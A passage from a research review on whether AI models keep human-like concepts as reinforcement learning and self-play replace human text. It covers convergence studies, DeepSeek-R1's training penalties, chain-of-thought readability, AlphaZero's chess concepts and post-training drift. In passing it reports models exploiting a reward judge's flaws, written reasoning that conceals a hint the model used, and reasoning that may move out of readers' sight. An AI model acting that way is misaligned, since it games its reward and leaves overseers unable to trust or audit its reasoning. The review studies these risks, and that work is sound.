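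The study used two-layer models and a 13-word language, a far simpler setting than frontier training. It mostly measured how models and people represent grammar. Brocanto2 has only four nouns, all for game pieces, so it offers little chance to detect differences in concepts such as "tree". The prediction model was also trained only on grammatical sentences, while the other two were trained on sentences with errors as well. The lack of a significant result doesn't prove that reward-trained models have no similarity to the brain. Most importantly, this reward-trained model started from random parameters, whereas frontier models start RL with concepts they learned by predicting trillions of tokens. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reward alone doesn't create human-like structure than that reward destroys it.

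Another brain study, Parra's (2025) *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared kinds of training data instead of objectives. It used language models to predict the brain activity of six people who read 243 sentences. Three similar models trained on protein sequences scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text-trained model scored 0.23. So the network design and the fill-in-the-blank objective are not enough by themselves to produce the higher scores. But the protein models had never been trained on English, so they were bound to represent English sentences badly. A fairer test of human text would compare it with other data about the things the sentences describe.

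### Whether the world teaches the same concepts anyway

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that capable models converge on the same picture of the world whatever data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and text are two kinds of shadow, and models trained on either should gradually recover the objects themselves. In AI alignment, the natural abstraction hypothesis similarly holds that the world favours certain categories and that most capable learners will find them.

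One reason to expect general models to converge on similar representations of the world is that fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best ones. If this is right, the share of training that comes from human text matters much less.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item $i$, they found its $k = 10$ nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same:

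$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, which might have learned the same quirks from the same text.

Later work supports parts of this. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision-only and language-only models share a structure of meaning that also reflects human judgements. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models trained to predict how a visual scene will change also converge, though the models' design limited how far. This training doesn't use human text, but the study compared the models only with one another, not with people.

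*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified, for each word, the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to output it. A single rotation roughly aligned these directions across language and vision models. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal representation of part of an image in a second model, which handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model named in that part of the image. This is good evidence that the shared structure affects behaviour, but the second model had also learned from human language.

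### How much convergence survives criticism

The original measurements showed a fairly weak match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 for one common pair of models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may place the same rough match nearest because nothing closer exists. In a large one, the nearest item might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption that names the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours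 instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between text and images stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Wider models can look more similar by chance, as unrelated maps do in Procrustes analysis, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and measured how high the scores still went. If the shuffled scores rarely exceed $\tau$, the corrected score is

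$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.30, the correction lowers an observed score of 0.40 to 0.14. It also reduced the correlation between a model's ability and a measure of the overall layout from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close together but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test.

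The two groups of critics agree more than this exchange suggests. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible standards of agreement from weak to strong. They point out that the hypothesis requires one of the strongest, while its evidence meets one of the weakest. Shared neighbours are good evidence of some common structure, but they don't show that models are approaching a single representation.

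Researchers also disagree about whether better models are still converging. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newest no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think poor captions partly explain this. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its match with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so cleaner descriptions seem to matter more than longer ones. But mathematical ability was not significantly related to how well the models matched. Even with good captions, text and image models matched each other much less closely than two models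 of the same kind.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared designs and data rather than a common model of reality. The result is a useful warning against measuring similarity without an untrained baseline, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Untrained networks mostly pass along the structure of their input, so two of them can look alike without having learned anything. Networks could become less alike overall during training and still come to share the categories that matter.

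Another difficulty is that photographs aren't independent of the people who chose what to photograph and how to frame it, and who uploaded far more pictures of cats than of soil. Phillip Isola, who helped propose the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". But both also reflect what people pay attention to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which models converge on the structure that generates their data. Human interests are part of that structure for most of today's training data.

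### What would tell the two explanations apart

Models could converge with one another without converging on human concepts. If the world has one best description, people may not have found it, and a sufficiently capable model could become less human-like as it approached that description. Weak evidence suggests that more capable models aren't always more human-like. In the triplet study, some open models produced more human-like maps than GPT-5.4 despite scoring much lower on a reasoning test. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models matched human ratings of sentences slightly less well than smaller ones, although the researchers suspect that their method of reading the models' activations caused this.

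A direct test would compare equally capable models trained on data with different amounts of human influence. The data could range from human text to plant genomes or automatic camera recordings of wild plants. Game-playing systems trained without human data are a partial version of this test. The test would be most useful on questions where human habits and the structure of the world suggest different answers.

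For example, most people would say a carrot is more like a potato than a hemlock, because they eat the roots of one and the tubers of the other. But carrots and hemlock belong to the same plant family and have similar leaves and flowers, so a model trained on genomes or on pictures of wild plants would probably choose hemlock at first. If the strong form of the convergence hypothesis is right, that model and the text-trained one should agree more and more as both improve. But if human text supplies the category, they should keep disagreeing even as they improve.

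Huh and colleagues could fairly reply that genomes contain nothing about cooking, since they accept that models can converge fully only when their data carries the same information. But "vegetable" depends on what people do with plants, so a model can learn it only from data that records human life, whether as text, video or something else. Convergence could preserve a category such as "cat" or "rock" with very little human text. It is much less likely to preserve categories that exist because of human purposes, and "deception", which matters most to auditors, may be one of them.

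## What happens to human concepts under reinforcement learning and self-play

A language model that learned categories such as "vegetable" or "deception" from human text could lose them during later RL, or stop relying on them. A system trained by RL from random parameters starts without these categories and will acquire them only if they help it earn reward. Frontier language models are an example of the first case, because they go through pretraining before RL. Researchers have studied the second case most closely in board games.

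### What holds a language model's concepts in place

RL starts from pretrained parameters, and small changes to them can be useful. Morris and colleagues raised a model's maths score with only 26 bytes of changes. If a model already distinguishes prime numbers from composite ones, it can earn more reward by applying that distinction more reliably. Learning a second version would take many updates and add no reward.

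The model also learns only from text it writes itself. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's attempts at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the early attempts resembled the text it had trained on. Shen and colleagues' chess models did learn moves that were nearly absent before RL, but a move has to occur before a reward can reinforce it. *TRACE* (2026) cites research by Yue and colleagues suggesting that RL with verifiable rewards may mostly re-weight lines of reasoning the base model already had. If so, the concepts in them probably survive too, though nobody can confirm that from the reasoning alone.

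People designed most of the environment in which a model trains during RL. R1-Zero practised on maths problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases, and a compiler accepts only languages that people designed. For R1's more general tasks, DeepSeek added a judge of helpfulness trained on 66,000 comparisons between answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, had chosen the preferred answer in those comparisons, so human preferences reached R1 indirectly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit the judge's flaws and drift away from what people prefer.

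### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Many RL recipes also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting one. In GRPO it is the last term of the formula, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

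The divergence is zero when both models give every text the same probability. It grows as the trained model writes more text that the reference model would rarely have written. DeepSeek estimates it from each attempt as

$$r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}$$

which is never negative and has the right average. The training procedure multiplies the result by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts it from the objective.

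In theory even a small $\beta$ preserves a great deal. Suppose the reference stays fixed, each attempt earns a simple reward $R(o)$, and training continues until no further improvement is possible. The model then ends up at

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every passing attempt gets the same boost, so the odds between any two of them stay exactly as they were in the reference model. Take the bug that dropped the last search result on each page. If the starting model wrote `end` ten times as often as `start+size`, the trained model would too, and a contorted rewrite that no programmer would submit would stay as rare beside them as before.

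Real training falls well short of this. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at 0.001. If RL has raised a word's probability from 1% to 50%, the penalty pushes it back down with a strength of $\beta(1 - r)$, or about 0.001. A passing attempt with an advantage of 1.73 pushes it up more than 1,700 times as hard. If the word is equally common in passing and failing attempts, the pushes from the reward cancel out over time, and the penalty's weak, steady pull remains. But the penalty will hardly slow a strange habit that helps even slightly.

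DeepSeek weakened the penalty further by replacing the reference model every 400 steps. Each new reference already included the drift that had built up, so the penalty measured only drift since the last replacement rather than total drift from the original reference.

The penalty also affects concepts only indirectly, because it compares the probabilities of texts. Two networks can assign the same probabilities while computing them from different internal categories, so a small divergence makes a large change in concepts less likely but doesn't rule it out.

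### What lets concepts drift

DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning before training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration, and it hoped to allow "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The rewards depended only on the answer's correctness and a simple format. A model trained this way can drift from one way of dividing up a problem to another without losing reward, as long as both lead to the same answers.

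Long training allows more time for this drift, and some changes appear late. R1-Zero came to write "wait" when reconsidering a step. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Short academic experiments would probably miss a change like that. DeepSeek also set a loose limit on the size of each update. For R1, it set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, so clipping began to limit reinforcement of a successful attempt only once that attempt had become eleven times as likely as when the model wrote it.

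Tasks that no person has solved also weaken the influence of human text. There is no worked solution to imitate, so the model's first guesses are less likely to succeed, and the reward reinforces whatever approach works. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so a developer would normally train it on slightly easier tasks first and work up to the unsolved ones. Small shifts away from human concepts at each stage could add up. We can't tell from R1-Zero whether this happens, because all its training problems had known answers.

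### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single piece of reasoning. DeepSeek traces this to the base model, which had learned from text in both languages. For R1 it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Reasoning with 5% foreign words loses 0.05 in reward. If a correct answer earns 1, mixing languages at that level increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

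To measure how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model both with and without it. Without the reward, the model's reasoning gradually became less consistent in language. With it, the language stayed consistent and the reasoning readable, while maths results were about the same and coding results fell slightly. The test doesn't show whether the loss would stay this small in a larger model or a much longer run.

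Mixing languages can help a model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model, to answer Chinese maths questions only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, though the same restriction helped on questions from China's university entrance exam. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks and mainly in their reasoning, while their final answers tend to stay in the user's language. This is consistent with training that rewards the answer and doesn't constrain the reasoning.

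A model that writes the Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English proof is still using the same concept, as bilingual people do when they switch languages. Language mixing shows that RL can make a model less consistent in its wording, but the words it switched to were still human words with their usual meanings.

Other changes in R1-Zero made its reasoning look more human. DeepSeek counted ten words that signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. (If that count is per answer, the words became rarer relative to text length, because the answers grew even faster.) In one algebra problem, the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Nobody had rewarded that phrasing, and RL seems to have amplified a habit the model had picked up from people thinking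 aloud.

### How readable reasoning is after heavy RL

The most reassuring measurements come from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five models' reasoning on hard science, maths and puzzle questions. It scored readability (whether a person could follow the text) and completeness (whether the text contained all the steps needed to reach the answer). Readability ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and completeness from 95.3% to 99.4%. The lowest-rated texts were convoluted or repetitive, but none was gibberish.

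These scores cover only correct answers, and a language model may be able to follow text that a person can't. Emmons and colleagues also tested the grader on deliberately spoiled reasoning, including imitations of the odd style that other researchers had found in some models. Readability scores fell to between 0% and 50%. This suggests the grader can detect much of the problem, which it didn't find in these five models.

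DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for readability, but DeepSeek had worked to make it readable. Before R1's first round of RL, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. When it later fine-tuned the model on successful attempts, it removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. R1's score shows that a developer can keep reasoning readable through RL. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without these steps, would have been a better test of what RL does by itself.

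Readable sentences can also leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models progressively longer openings of each piece and measured how often those models then reached the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came second to last in helping weaker models. Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7% for readability.

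Roytburg and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest on usefulness to weaker models. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were the third and fourth most accurate models, and they ranked first and third on usefulness. Across all models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only −0.39. The weaker models were also very small, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, so a step they couldn't fill in might be obvious to a person.

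The strangest wording comes from models whose full reasoning the public can't read. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that works with OpenAI and has access to this reasoning. As training proceeded, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became far more common than in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that they have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to pin down. One model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a maths problem and then continued solving it.

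This is one researcher's estimate, reported second-hand, and the published examples are not a random sample. One participant in the discussion of a forum post, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, withdrew an earlier claim that the odd words were rare, but still objected that outsiders see only hand-picked cases. An average readability score and striking excerpts can both be accurate, especially when they describe different models.

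Final answers have become harder to read too, according to Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They compared answers from frontier models with paraphrases of the same content and found that the models overused several constructions that slow readers down, including rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs. The effect was smaller in essays and differed between models. Their explanation, quoted in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), is that training for maths, code and reasoning creates "a pressure for information density". That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of other training stages.

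Written reasoning may also become less informative because models write down less of their reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a design that allows more computation before each token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. A much deeper model's visible text could be clear and still omit most of its reasoning.

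### Why odd wording is weak evidence about concepts

An odd word can be a new label for an ordinary concept. Schoen observed that "craft" often marks the point where a model stops working on the problem and starts composing its answer, as in "let's craft message to final". People also distinguish between working something out and writing it up. Anyone who learned this use of "craft" would understand the sentence, so the wording has changed more than the concept.

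A word might also have no function. RL rewards or penalises every token of an attempt together, so a meaningless habit can spread because it happened to appear in successful attempts. Researchers could test this by deleting or replacing the word and checking whether the model still solves the problem. If accuracy stays the same, "marinade" was probably filler. If accuracy falls, the word was helping the model solve the problem, but researchers would still have to find out how.

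Normal wording is equally weak evidence that concepts are normal. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemma used "lack" for a terse answer but otherwise wrote fluent English. *TRACE* collects several findings that written reasoning can inaccurately describe how a model reached its answer. In one, reasoning models that had exploited a hint disclosed this less than half the time. In another, models often gave the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning.

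A direct test would examine the same model's activations before and after RL. Researchers could check whether a probe for deception that worked before RL still works afterwards, and whether the model still represents carrots as similar to potatoes. The closest result so far comes from the 77-model study's comparison of training stages, where RL had no consistent effect on similarity judgements in three small models.

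### How AlphaZero learned chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. It trained in a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate $v$ of the final result.
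2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the promising ones.
3. AlphaZero chooses a move based on the search, for both sides in turn, until the game ends in a result $z$.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's preferences and the result.

Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, the last step minimises

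$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search's effort that went to that move. Because the search looks ahead, its preferences are usually better than the network's first guess. The network learns from them, which makes the next search better still. People supplied the rules, the network design and the search procedure, but no games and no advice about good play.

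AlphaZero nevertheless acquired many concepts that chess players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that found human-like concepts in its network. They also looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated positions with a given concept from positions without it. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, these directions correctly separated 90% to 92% of new examples, even in layers close to the output. When the researchers strengthened a concept whose direction separated positions well, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so these concepts seem to affect its choice of move.

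This is some of the best evidence that a reward can produce human-like concepts without human text. In the artificial-language experiment, by contrast, the reward-trained model showed no significant match with learners' brains. One likely reason is that chess demands much more of a learner. A player who ignores king safety keeps losing, while a model that judges short sentences as right or wrong may find a shortcut. But chess also favours agreement between people and machines, because its rules are exact and people have spent centuries working out which ideas win games. In a field that people understand poorly, the concepts that earn reward might overlap much less with existing human concepts.

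### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues also searched for concepts that human players lack. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it rejected. They then looked for the sparsest direction $v$, meaning one that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible, that satisfies

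$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan.

Few candidates passed the next two tests. To check whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it, then measured how often that version chose the same move as the final version in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from as many positions in human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

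Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They solved one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for that set, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages and puzzle totals that Schut and colleagues report imply these counts:

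| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to a square it could have reached in one move. The extra move helps because the advanced pawn leaves the black king more exposed, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the white queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square, and called AlphaZero's approach "clever" after seeing its calculations. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before seeing the calculations and two of four afterwards.

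Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn in this way is an old idea, but AlphaZero used it in a new way. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in its priorities. It gives less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity, and it moves readily between the two sides of the board. The reward may explain some of this. AlphaZero gains nothing by winning quickly, and it always plays an equally skilled opponent, so it has no reason to simplify a position or set traps as a tired person might.

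The study is small and has no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from easier puzzles in the second set or from practice at guessing what AlphaZero would play. Learning also failed in some cases. For example, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. And because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, they can't say how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans would be unable to learn. They do show that people, or at least some of the best players in the world, can learn a concept that is missing from human play.

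### Human concepts in a chess transformer

A more recent study seems to point the other way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used simple probes to test for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). The probes detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would be right about half the time if positions with and without the concept were equally common.

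Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions, by 4 to 11 percentage points with the most accurate method. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift toward "alien representations" as it optimises for performance.

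This model's fading concepts are not evidence about RL, because Ruoss, Deletang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it by supervised learning. They took positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, had the chess program Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves, and trained the network to predict those evaluations. The model never played against itself or received a reward.

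They may not be evidence of alien thinking either. The last layers of this network have to produce the value of a single move, and by that point the network may already have used the fact that a knight has an outpost and no longer need to store it. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why information about individual pieces was slightly harder to recover from the part of AlphaZero that estimates the result. A fairer test of whether stronger play drives out human concepts would compare the same layers in weaker and stronger versions of one model.

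Human concepts stayed more readable near the output of AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, than near the output of the network that learned from positions in human games. The two studies drew their human concepts from the same puzzle collection, and AlphaZero's late layers still separated them with about 90% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in design and the studies selected different concepts.

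### Language models that set their own tasks

Two training methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, bring a kind of self-play to language models. In both, a model invents its own problems, so developers don't need human-written tasks.

In Absolute Zero, a single model proposes short Python problems and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code provides the answer. If the model solves a proposed problem in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposal earns

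$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \end{cases}$$

so the best problems are hard but not impossible.

R-Zero uses two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and the challenger gets the highest reward when about half of those answers match the most common one. The most common answer then serves as the correct one for training the solver. No program or person checks that answer, so training can reinforce a mistake that the solver makes consistently.

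In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, "zero data" means that people supply no training tasks. Both methods still start from pretrained language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which have already learned from an enormous amount of text. People also wrote the instructions for what kind of problem to propose. Absolute Zero depends on Python, which people designed. R-Zero depends even more heavily on the pretrained model, because the model's own answers determine what counts as correct.

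This starting point is hard to do without. A chess program that plays random legal moves still wins some games, and it can learn from those wins. A language model with random parameters produces random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing one particular ten-token program is about 1 in $10^{50}$. Many programs would be acceptable, but far too few to offset those odds, so the model would almost never receive a reward.

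Absolute Zero and R-Zero therefore remove the human-written tasks but keep the parameters learned from human text. The models' concepts could still drift, because both methods select problems by difficulty, and over a long run this could produce problems that human categories do little to help solve. Both teams measured how accurately their models solved problems, which leaves open whether the models' concepts changed.

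## Whether and when a smaller human share could weaken the pull

The worry that future models will lose their human-like concepts depends on four premises:

1. Training on human text causes the match between models' concepts and people's.
2. The human share of training is falling.
3. What replaces human text does not cause the same match.
4. Later training can undo what earlier training taught.

The argument needs only the first three premises if a developer replaces human text with something else. If the developer keeps all the text and adds a long run of RL, it also needs the fourth.

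### Human text and its replacements

Human text can clearly teach a model many human categories. It may not be necessary for all of them, since AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts from self-play alone. The premise that models learn human categories because they train on human text is safest for categories that depend on human purposes, such as "vegetable" or "deception".

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models predict human behaviour, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people had to judge whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A good model of people has to give such mistakes a reasonable probability. The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, had an average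 log loss of 1.557 per response, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%.

That model had only been pretrained. Newer generations of pretrained Qwen models also predicted people better than older ones. This is what one would expect if learning to predict human text teaches a model about people, and the trend shows no sign yet that pretraining is losing this effect.

The human share is falling by some measures, such as the portion of compute that Cursor uses for text prediction, but a rising RL share doesn't always mean less human text. *RLP* describes a method that uses RL compute to predict ordinary text. *PretrainZero* describes a similar method for models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, in which the model picks out informative content from Wikipedia and learns through RL to predict it by reasoning.

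Replacements for human text also vary in how much human influence they carry. A rewritten web page keeps most of its source's categories, while a string of random brackets has none. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on transcripts from an earlier version of their dataset, and found that the fine-tuning improved its predictions of people's behavior, even in experiments outside its training data. Later training can therefore strengthen a model's match with people if its content is about people.

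Images may be a poor substitute for text in pulling models toward human-like concepts. When Studdiford and colleagues accounted for the other properties of their 77 models, those pretrained on images as well as text had slightly less human-like similarity maps. The effect was barely statistically significant, and models that handle images may differ in ways the analysis missed.

### What post-training does to a model that learned from people

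Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The effect, measured as Cohen's $d$ (a difference divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. By convention even 0.2 is small, but the effect is growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in version 2 to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5.

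The models' most likely answer matched the human one less often after post-training, which shouldn't happen if they had only become more consistent than people. The largest gaps were in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

This is a loss of human-like behaviour, but not necessarily of human-like concepts. People who study logic stop making some common mistakes, but they still understand the words everyone else uses.

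Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, also looked inside the models. They took four post-trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on maths or programming problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or RL with verifiable rewards. They then checked 15 aspects of behaviour, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction.

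Fine-tuning changed the behaviour scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and RL by 1.5. Of 60 combinations of model and behaviour measure, 18 clearly shifted after fine-tuning and three after RL. For seven concepts, including sycophancy, stereotypes and power-seeking, the researchers also found the direction in each model's activations that separates contrasting examples. Fine-tuning weakened this separation and RL preserved it.

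Late in fine-tuning, some behaviours moved back toward their starting values while the activations kept moving further from theirs. An auditor who tested only behaviour would have thought the model was returning to its original state.

These results are evidence against the premise that RL undoes earlier learning, but the runs used small models and narrow tasks. The RL also included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to fine-tuning in two of the models, average drift fell from 4.7 points to 2.3 at the strongest setting. The penalty, which DeepSeek set very low for R1-Zero, may therefore be part of the reason RL disturbed earlier learning so little.

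The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A reasoning model has usually been through both fine-tuning and RL, so we can't tell from Binz and colleagues' comparison which of them caused the loss. Studdiford and colleagues found a third pattern, in which fine-tuning usually made similarity judgements more human-like and RL had no consistent effect. After post-training, a model can group animals more as people do and still be worse than before at predicting people's mistakes.

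### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers want to leave human data behind. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly by acting in an environment and observing what happens. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found the field of RL. They give several reasons:

- Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model.
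- New theorems and scientific discoveries lie outside existing human knowledge, so no human text contains them.
- A person who judges an action before seeing its results will mark down good strategies that people don't yet appreciate.
- Human language is probably not the most efficient medium for thought.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of imitation with a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same.

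The first reason looks weaker than it did in 2025. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI have each pretrained on only about a tenth of the estimated stock of public text, and OpenAI's figures suggest that its pretraining improved faster in 2026. The other reasons don't depend on a shortage of text.

Silver and Sutton give an example in which a small human share was still useful. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL, so people wrote about 0.1% of the proofs. But people also designed the formal language and chose the axioms on which all the proofs rely.

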